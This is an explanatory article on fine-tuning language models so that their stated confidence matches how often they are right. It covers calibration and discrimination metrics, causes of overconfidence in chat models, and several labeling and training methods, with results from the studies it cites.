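# Fine-tuning language models to state calibrated confidence: methods, results, cost and access

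## What it means for a model's stated confidence to be calibrated

Calibration fine-tuning is the further training of a language model so that its stated confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. For example, a model that states 70% confidence on a set of questions should get about 70% of them right (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*). Confidence that a model writes out as part of its answer, as a number or a phrase, is called *verbalized confidence*. A chat model asked for the capital of Australia might express it by replying "Canberra, 95% confident".

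Most chat models are miscalibrated, and they usually state too much confidence. This matters when people use the stated confidence to decide, for instance, which answers to check by hand or when an automated system should stop instead of acting. Fine-tuning can reduce the miscalibration, and both the improvement and the cost can be measured. People often claim that this kind of fine-tuning is impossible on a closed model, one whose developer does not release the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

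### Stated confidence and token probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one from that distribution. The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer is a probability for the whole answer. This may seem to give the model a confidence already, without its having to state one.

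But the product is the probability of one string, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives probability 0.45 to the reply "Canberra", 0.30 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.20 to "It's Canberra, not Sydney". The claim has a total probability of 0.95 across the three wordings, yet each wording has a probability below 0.5. The problem is worse for long answers, because each extra word multiplies the probability by another factor below one, even if it doesn't change the claim. Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid the problem because the answer comes from a short fixed list, and a researcher can rescale the probabilities over that list to sum to one.

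Token probability can also be too high. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and measured its confidence as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The model had typically settled on an answer during its reasoning, so those tokens were highly probable by the time it wrote them.

A verbalized confidence applies to the claim itself, however it is worded, and anyone who can prompt the model can read it. Its weakness is that it is also generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, explains that models learn from their training text how people express confidence, which is different from how often those people are right. Nothing in the architecture ties a written "95%" to a 95% anywhere inside the model, so training has to create any such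 link.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Take *n* answers. For answer *i*, let $p_i$ be the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level *q* that the model uses,

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q.$$

Calibration is a property of a model on a collection of questions, so a model can be calibrated on one collection and far off on another. A single answer is either right or wrong, and as Damani and colleagues point out, its "chance" of being right only makes sense relative to limited information or computation.

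The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is best. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of bins affects the result. A wide bin can hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident groups of answers average out.

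The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, states 90% each time, and gets six right. All ten answers fall in one bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.30. To compute the Brier score, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33.

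A second model always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0, a perfect result. Its confidence is also useless for deciding which answers to check, because every answer carries the same number. What it lacks is *discrimination*, the ability of the confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

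$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\, n_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i\,\text{right}} \; \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl( \mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j] \Bigr)$$

A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The model that always gives 60% confidence scores 0.5 because every pair ties. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

AUROC has the opposite blind spot. It looks only at the order of the confidences, so a model that says 95% when right and 85% when wrong gets a perfect score while overstating badly on every wrong answer. All three models in this table are right 60% of the time:

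| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

The Brier score penalizes both faults. For a model that always states the same confidence *c* and has accuracy *a*, it equals (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The first model's score of 0.33 is the sum of 0.09 for miscalibration and 0.24 for failing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second model's score is only the 0.24. The Brier score cannot replace the other two measures, because a single score does not show which fault produced it and also changes with accuracy.

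Real systems can be poorly calibrated even when their confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the task the model trained on, the answer-token probabilities that Damani and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the seven methods they compared, but an ECE of 0.36. The probabilities ranked answers informatively but were far too high. Someone with a set of graded answers can correct this by remapping the numbers, but if a model gives 60% confidence to every answer, remapping can't make its confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

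The Brier score has a further property that makes it usable as a training target: it is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Suppose the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on *q*, so the minimum lies at *q* = *p*, and any misstatement raises the expected score by the square of its size. If the absolute difference |*q* − *y*| replaces the square, the expected score becomes *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). Whenever *p* is above one half, the best policy is then to claim 100%, so a model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, −log *q* for a right answer and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, is also proper. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit, since a wrong answer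 at 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty.

### Why chat models overstate

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model in several stages. There is evidence that more than one of these stages contributes to miscalibration.

Instruction tuning, which comes first, trains a model on example requests with good replies. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of three open models before and after this training, using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. With one set of training examples, the ECE of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.05 to 0.32 on a multilingual knowledge test, while its accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%. ECE also rose, by smaller amounts, for most other combinations of model, data and test, though Mistral-7B's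 calibration improved slightly on one of the two tests. Because these results come from token probabilities, they are only indirect evidence about the confidence a model states in writing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training stage usually blamed for overconfidence. Human raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model is trained to score well on those predictions. No step checks stated confidence against the truth, so if raters favor replies that sound sure, the model learns to sound sure. Miao and Ungar (2026) write in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that instruction tuning and RLHF both push verbalized confidence towards the top of the scale. They take this claim from earlier studies and did not test it themselves, but their measurements are consistent with it. The base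 version of Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of between 59% and 67% over a test, and the instruction-tuned version stated 88%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 19% to 52% for the base version and 88% after tuning. These averages show that tuning is associated with higher stated confidence, but without matching accuracies they don't show how much of the rise is error.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind current reasoning models, uses a standard reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of how sure the model claimed to be. A guess with a 10% chance of success receives 0.1 on average and "I don't know" receives 0, so guessing always has the higher expected reward. Benchmarks reinforce the habit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that most evaluations grade on accuracy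 alone and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

Damani and colleagues ran this kind of training on Qwen2.5-7B, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right. Its stated confidence carried no information. The AUROC was 0.50, and the Brier score and the ECE both equaled the share of wrong answers, 0.37, as they would for a model that always says 100%. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before, 53.9% after) and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which was again the share of wrong answers. Including calibration in the reward changes these results considerably.

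A model that states its confidence poorly may still hold information about whether it is right. Miao and Ungar fitted a linear predictor to the internal activations of the base Qwen2.5-7B and found a direction that tracked how often the model got a question right, with a correlation of 0.80. A different, nearly perpendicular direction tracked the confidence the model stated. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found the same gap in an instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 4B. It stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia answers and was right on 57.2%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while a predictor using the model's last layer reached 0.81 on the same questions. Both studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial ones. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning is worth trying, because it may only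 need to connect an existing signal to the confidence the model states.

Part of the overconfidence may also be a statistical artefact. People show a "hard-easy effect", with overconfidence on difficult questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in language models. The researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death, given sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They took the true probabilities from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. The models moved towards underconfidence as the margin widened.

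### How overconfident are the models of 2025 and 2026?

How well calibrated a model appears depends heavily on the test. In a preregistered study of 11 models, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across all their question sets. The nine-point gap combines opposite errors, because the models were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles and on spotting false answers but underconfident on school science and reading comprehension. On the life-expectancy task, reasoning models were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 against 0.15. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

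Results on current models conflict. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers, averaging about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was "buried". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which tested models on filling gaps in proofs, reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and worse results for the other models. When GPT-5.2 stated its highest level of confidence, that confidence was almost exactly right, with an error of 0.008. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was only 41%, which shows that a model can be fairly well calibrated on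 a task it does badly.

ConfidenceBench gives the most favourable results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, it would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidences helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in every category. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing, and the worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time.

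The longest public series of calibration figures is on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder test of 2,500 expert-level questions built with the Center for AI Safety. The leaderboard lists accuracy and, for most models, calibration error. This is a root-mean-square error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore weigh more, and the result is never smaller than the ECE on the same bins. At the launch in early 2025, models had accuracy under 10% and calibration errors above 80%. After the leaderboard's September 2026 update, the most accurate entry had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. The next two were practically tied on accuracy, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but had calibration errors of 20% and 51%, so accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration at this level. Scale Labs lists no calibration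 error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest entries. Scale's figures from February 2026, which the reference entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces with model names, put the calibration error of Claude Opus 4.6 at 46% and that of GPT-5 Pro at 49%.

These errors probably overstate the problem for everyday use. The organisers kept only questions that had stumped several leading models, which selects for cases where a model sounds sure and is wrong. An outside review also suggested that around 30% of the answer key for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is counted as overconfident. Still, calibration can differ greatly between tests. Claude Opus 4.6 is underconfident on ConfidenceBench but has a calibration error of 46% here. A buyer who wants to know whether a model's "90%" is reliable has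 to measure it on questions like their own.

Discrimination gets less attention, and even accurate models can lack it. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 was the most accurate of the eight systems, but its stated confidence did not correlate significantly with correctness (−0.09).

### Ways to train, and the access they require

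*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. For each example, the training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the target output more probable. To teach confidence this way, someone has to write a target such as "Canberra. Confidence: 70%", and so has to decide how to set the 70%.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It replaces a *d* × *k* weight matrix *W* with *W* + *sBA*, where *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *k*, *s* is a fixed scaling factor, and *r* is the rank, which the user keeps small. With a rank of 16, which Cacioli used, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

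*Reinforcement learning* (RL) does not need target outputs. The model produces its own outputs, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can depend on anything the program can compute, including the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Nobody has to supply the right confidence in advance, because a proper scoring rule gives the right confidence the highest average reward.

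How a person can use these methods depends on their access to the model. *White-box access* means having the model's weights, which lets a person read its internal values and train it with any loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce). ffrench-Constant and colleagues use "white-box" more loosely for any method that reads token probabilities. Some providers return those probabilities for closed models too, but receiving them does not let a person train the model.

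A *fine-tuning API* is a service through which a provider trains a closed model on a customer's data and lets the customer prompt the resulting model without seeing its weights. The provider decides which models and training methods to offer. *Black-box access* lets a user send prompts and read outputs but not train the model, so the user can only improve the prompts or correct the model's stated confidence afterward.

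## Fine-tuning on confidence labels

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target for every example, and no dataset records how confident a model ought to be. The right figure depends on the model, so an answer key can't show that a particular model should be 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Human judgments of difficulty don't help much either. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on sums like 2 × 3 × 7. Grading the model's answer gives only a 1 or a 0, while its chance of being right is usually somewhere in between.

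Researchers create the confidence label by estimating the chance that a model's answer is correct from something they can observe, such as the model's accuracy on similar questions or how often it repeats the answer. Any errors in the estimate carry over to the fine-tuned model's stated confidence.

Fine-tuning also treats the confidence as text, so when the target is "80%", the usual loss penalizes "79%" as much as "10%". The model learns how often each label follows a given kind of question, and if it then writes the most probable token, it states the most common label rather than the average. Suppose 55% of the training examples that resemble a question are labeled 95% and the rest 5%. The average label is about 55%, but the model will write 95%.

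### Accuracy on similar questions

Lin and colleagues labeled each of GPT-3's answers with its accuracy on that type of question. They built a test suite called CalibratedMath, which has 21 arithmetic tasks ranging from addition to naming a prime number below some limit. Most tasks split further into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written, and GPT-3 found some sub-tasks much harder than others. The labeling went as follows:

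1. Draw 100 questions from a sub-task and record GPT-3's answers.
2. Compute the share of those answers that are right.
3. Attach that share, as a whole percentage, to all 100 answers, including the wrong ones.
4. Repeat for about a hundred sub-tasks, which gives roughly 10,000 examples, and fine-tune GPT-3 to write the percentage after the question and answer.

The training set contained only addition, subtraction and close relatives such as rounding. The researchers tested the model on two other sets, "Multi-answer", whose questions have many correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), and "Multiply-divide", whose questions have one. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on Multi-answer, so a model that had only learned to state low confidence would be underconfident on Multi-answer.

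The table gives their results as percentages, and lower is better. "Gap" is a calibration error like the ECE, except that every bin holds the same number of answers.

| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: gap | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number, after fine-tuning | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated as one of five words, after fine-tuning | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
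| Token probability of the answer, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Token probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| One constant number, fitted on the training set | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Regression on surface features of the question | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear predictor on GPT-3 embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

For the "True" row, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to judge its own answer as true or false and used the probability of "True" as the confidence.

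Only one of the two test sets, Multi-answer, supports the claim that stated confidence generalizes better than token probability. On that set, the stated number beats both token-probability methods by a wide margin. On Multiply-divide, it does worse than both and no better than a constant. The constant is hard to beat there because GPT-3's accuracy on Multiply-divide is close to its accuracy on the training tasks.

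The range of the training labels mattered a lot. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead, where labels above 50% hardly occur, the gap on Multi-answer rose from 16.4 to 40.7. Their results suggest that the fine-tuned model writes a figure such as "96%" only if that exact figure appeared in training. A training set of hard questions would therefore leave the model unable to state high confidence on easy ones.

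Group labels are also inaccurate for some individual questions. GPT-3 surely finds 10 × 10 easy, but the question gets a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard. Training can even penalize stated confidence that is more accurate than the label. Suppose a model gets one of two questions in a group right, so both carry the label 50%. If it states 100% on the right answer and 0% on the wrong one, its confidence is perfect, yet training pushes both numbers toward 50%. The researchers saw this effect after about 2,700 examples, when GPT-3 kept fitting the labels more closely but its error on individual answers stopped falling or got worse, so they ended the training there.

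GPT-3 may not have needed fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also tried putting randomly chosen labeled examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model. The comparison somewhat favors prompting, because the researchers averaged the prompted model's five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability, but used only the fine-tuned model's top choice. Averaging helps most when examples are few. Still, fifty examples cover only a small part of the question types, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned from them what makes arithmetic hard. The researchers tentatively conclude that it already had features related to its own accuracy and learned from the examples which ones to use. This fits the evidence from internal activations in newer models.

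The regression in the table tests whether GPT-3 simply learned rules of thumb such as "large numbers mean low confidence". It uses the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It does worse than the fine-tuned model on most measures, although its Brier score on Multi-answer is 29.7, close to the 29.0 for confidence stated in words. The model did not need words that describe confidence. Arbitrary names ("john", "sam", "matt") worked very slightly better than "low", "medium" and "high", so the researchers used the names.

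### Agreement among repeated samples

Unlike arithmetic questions, most questions don't come sorted by type. An alternative is to ask the model the same question many times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and count how often it gives each answer.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. After merging different wordings of the same answer, there are seven for Sydney, two for Canberra and one for Melbourne. There are two ways to turn these samples into a label:

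- *Agreement* is the share of samples that give a particular answer. It is 70% for Sydney and 20% for Canberra, and nobody needs an answer key to compute it. A model trained on agreement learns to write "Sydney, 70%".
- *Share correct* is the share of samples that match the answer key, here 20%. It estimates the model's chance of getting this question right, so every answer to the question receives the same 20%, whether it is Sydney or Canberra.

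Labeling confidence by how often the model's sampled answers agree fails when the model repeats a mistake. Labeling it by the share of sampled answers that are correct avoids this problem on the training questions, but it can't teach the model to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

Both are also noisy. With *n* samples and a true share *p*, the standard error is

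$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 14 percentage points for *p* = 0.7 and ten samples. A hundred samples reduce it to about 5 points.

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) sampled a hundred responses to each of 90,000 questions from HotpotQA. They used a text-embedding model to group responses with similar meanings, then checked one response from each group against the answer key. The correct response became the target answer, and its confidence label was its group's share of the hundred samples, rounded to a whole number out of ten. In the Australia example, the target would be "Canberra" with a confidence of 2. GPT-4 then compared the responses from different groups and wrote a short first-person explanation of why the model was uncertain, which also went into the training example.

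Xu and colleagues dropped any question for which none of the responses was correct. This kept wrong answers out of the training data, but it also removed the questions the model always gets wrong, where its confidence should be lowest.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on these examples. Fine-tuning alone tended to produce confidences that were too similar, so they added a stage of reinforcement learning. They also trained the same model on alternative labels. The table shows the model's error on HotpotQA and its average error on the five other question sets.

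| Training | HotpotQA | Average of five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None, confidence by prompting | 0.667 | 0.504 |
| Group-accuracy labels | 0.360 | 0.461 |
| Agreement labels | 0.383 | 0.414 |
| SaySelf, fine-tuning only | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| SaySelf with reinforcement learning | 0.356 | 0.338 |

To make the group-accuracy labels, the researchers sorted the HotpotQA questions into clusters and labelled each question with the accuracy in its cluster. These labels worked well on HotpotQA and poorly elsewhere, as one would expect if the model had learned facts about the clusters. A test on unanswerable questions also fits this explanation. The model trained on group-accuracy labels stated about 30% confidence on average whether or not a question had an answer, while the full SaySelf model stated 50% on unanswerable questions and 74% on answerable ones.

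Xu and colleagues' error figures for SaySelf are weak evidence of good calibration, and they aren't comparable with ECE values from other work. The paper calls the measure ECE, but its formula is the average absolute difference between each confidence and its outcome, with no bins. A model can lower this error by exaggerating its confidence. The full SaySelf model got 35.9% of the HotpotQA questions right, so a model that gave the same answers and always stated 0% would score 0.359. SaySelf scored 0.356. On HaluEval, a hallucination test, the model was right 84% of the time. Always stating 100% there would score 0.158, while SaySelf scored 0.266. The researchers do also report better AUROC than all the methods they compared, which constant confidence could not produce.

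The written explanations seem to help. Without them, the average error on the other five sets rose from 0.338 to 0.409, even with the reinforcement learning. It is unclear why they help, but a written summary of the disagreement may give the model something to base its confidence number on.

### Mapping sample frequencies to accuracy

A model that gives the same answer seven times in ten isn't necessarily right 70% of the time. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, therefore measure how frequency relates to accuracy before they write any labels:

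1. Take questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on, and sample each one 100 times.
2. Merge equivalent answers and compute the frequency of each.
3. Fit a curve from frequency to observed accuracy by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down.
4. Pass each answer's frequency through the curve, and turn the result into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", each covering a fifth of the scale.
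5. Fine-tune the model on its own answers with these phrases attached.

Suppose answers with a frequency of 0.7 are right 45% of the time, and answers with a frequency of 0.2 are right 10% of the time. "Sydney", at 0.7, then gets "medium confidence", and "Canberra", at 0.2, gets "very low confidence". The label for Sydney is too high, but it matches the average accuracy of answers the model gives that often. Unlike the share of correct samples, these labels can differ between two answers to the same question.

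Hager and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3B. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. Each table cell gives the result for the original model when asked for its confidence, then the result for the fine-tuned model.

| Model and test | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy when confidence is high |
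|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.59 → 0.69 | 64% → 60% | 64% → 77% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.55 → 0.74 | 61% → 53% | 65% → 76% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.54 → 0.63 | 72% → 71% | 74% → 80% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.55 → 0.78 | 69% → 65% | 71% → 83% |

Discrimination improved in every case. The fine-tuned models also had a higher AUROC than a method that draws 20 samples for every new question and groups them by meaning. Before training, Llama-3B's stated confidence on SocialIQA did not track its accuracy, which was 68% at the lowest confidence level and 65% at the highest. The five confidence phrases have no exact numerical values, so the researchers report no ECE. They judge calibration by the accuracy of the answers under each phrase. After training, accuracy rose with stated confidence.

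Accuracy fell in all four cases. Hager and colleagues don't consider the losses notable, but eight points on MMLU is a high price for better confidence. Part of it may come from training on wrong answers. They tested this on a small model, Instruct-T5, by varying how many wrong answers they added for each question:

| Wrong answers added per question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
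| Accuracy | 52.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% | 44.7% |

Training on wrong answers labeled with low confidence improves discrimination, but it also teaches the model to give wrong answers. The researchers recommend adding few such examples, and used at most one per question in their main experiments.

The mapping step raised Llama-3B's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.680 to 0.784. The gain probably comes from where the boundaries between the five phrases fall, since a curve that never goes down can't reverse the order of two answers. If most raw frequencies are close to 1, nearly all the answers get "very high confidence" without the mapping, which spreads them out.

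The method assumes that the model hasn't already trained on the questions used to fit the curve, which is hard to guarantee when developers don't disclose their training data. Hager and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using FLAN-T5, which had already trained on the questions. Its trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.873, but token probability did better, at 0.892. For Instruct-T5, which hadn't seen the questions, trained confidence did better, at 0.751 compared with 0.667 for token probability.

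### What happens when low labels disappear

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B, the model with near-maximum confidence on almost all its trivia answers, to state how often it answered a question correctly. He preregistered the design and success criteria. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he sampled ten answers from the model and converted the number correct to a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Two correct answers, as in the Australia example, give 25%. The training target was the model's most frequent answer followed by this percentage.

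The plan included a filter that kept a question only if the most frequent answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't train on wrong answers. After training with this filter, AUROC on new trivia questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped after this failure.

The cause was the distribution of the labels. Gemma got 963 of the 2,000 questions right in all ten samples and 729 wrong in all ten, with only 308 in between. The filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low labels. Almost every remaining example was labeled 95%, so the model could fit the training set by writing 95% every time.

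Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again, which was not in the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. As a control, he trained another copy with the same labels shuffled among the questions, and it reached only 0.501. The improvement therefore came from the match between labels and questions, not from practice in writing percentages.

The rescued model separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely, but its stated confidence is not well calibrated. It stated 5% on 494 of the 1,000 test questions and 95% on 498, with hardly anything in between. The answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so both figures are off by 17 to 18 points. Training on the most common label would produce this pattern when 85% of the labels are at the two ends of the scale. Replacing the two stated values with 22% and 77%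 would make the model fairly well calibrated, but it would still have only two levels of confidence.

Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training data can't be the main reason, because the filtered run had none and its accuracy fell just as much. But accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, although Cacioli had trained only on trivia. He treats this gain with caution because the model had changed how it wrote its answers, and the copy trained on shuffled labels is a poor control here, since it produced a readable answer on only 66 of 498 questions. The experiment used one model and one random seed, so the rescue needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

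SaySelf's filter is less drastic than Cacioli's. It keeps a question if any group of sampled answers is correct, however small the group, so some low confidence labels remain. Both filters have the reasonable aim of not teaching wrong answers, but both remove examples that the model needs in order to learn when to be unsure.

### Training the confidence but not the answer

Wrong answers can stay in the training data without being taught to the model if the loss is computed only on the stated confidence. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, with training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They let the model write its reasoning and answer, then asked for its confidence. The confidence label was the share of ten samples that matched the answer key.

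Two small open models were fine-tuned with LoRA. The training data did not include MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, or ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
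| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.54 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.54 → 0.62 |

Accuracy rose in every row. The comparison with the other studies is imperfect because they used different models and questions, but it suggests that the accuracy losses in those studies came from training on the answers rather than on the confidence.

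More surprisingly, the model's reasoning also changed, though no training example had shown it how to reason. On GSM8K, the Llama model began writing phrases such as "let me double-check" and redoing its calculations. GPT-4.1, which Jang and colleagues used as a judge, found self-checking in 20% of the responses, compared with less than 1.5% before training. Self-checking was concentrated in low-confidence responses, and responses at the lowest confidence level were nearly five times as long as the original model's. The same weights produce the reasoning and the confidence, so training one can change the other, but the study doesn't establish why training on confidence led to more self-checking.

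To test whether the labels caused this or any fine-tuning would have, the researchers repeated the training with random labels. Responses were about 49 tokens shorter than with the real labels, close to the original length, and most of the accuracy gain disappeared. This supports the view that the real labels caused the longer reasoning. But ECE was only about 0.05 worse, at roughly 0.11, which is still half the original model's error. A good part of the improvement in ECE therefore seems to come from the model no longer stating near-certainty all the time, which it can learn without any information about which answers are right. For this kind of training, AUROC is the better test of whether the labels taught the model anything.

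The position of the confidence statement also mattered. When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below the original model's, and fell sharply unless the researchers penalized it for moving away from the original model's token probabilities. When they left out the question "How confident are you in your previous answer?" and had the model just write a number, training collapsed.

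### Reading the label from the model's activations

The labels so far all come from the model's outputs, but they can also come from a *probe*, a small predictor that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared probes with stated confidence in five open models. After the model had answered, the best probes' ECE was lower by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on math, and their AUROC was higher by 0.07 to 0.15. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap for a model that predicts real-world events. Its probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Predictions stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time.

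If the probe's score is better than the model's stated confidence, researchers can train the model to state that score instead, as in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026). A linear probe uses the activations just before the answer to score responses that the model has already written. The researchers replace the confidence in each response with the probe's score and fine-tune the base model of the same family on the edited responses. After training, the model states the number itself, so the probe is no longer needed.

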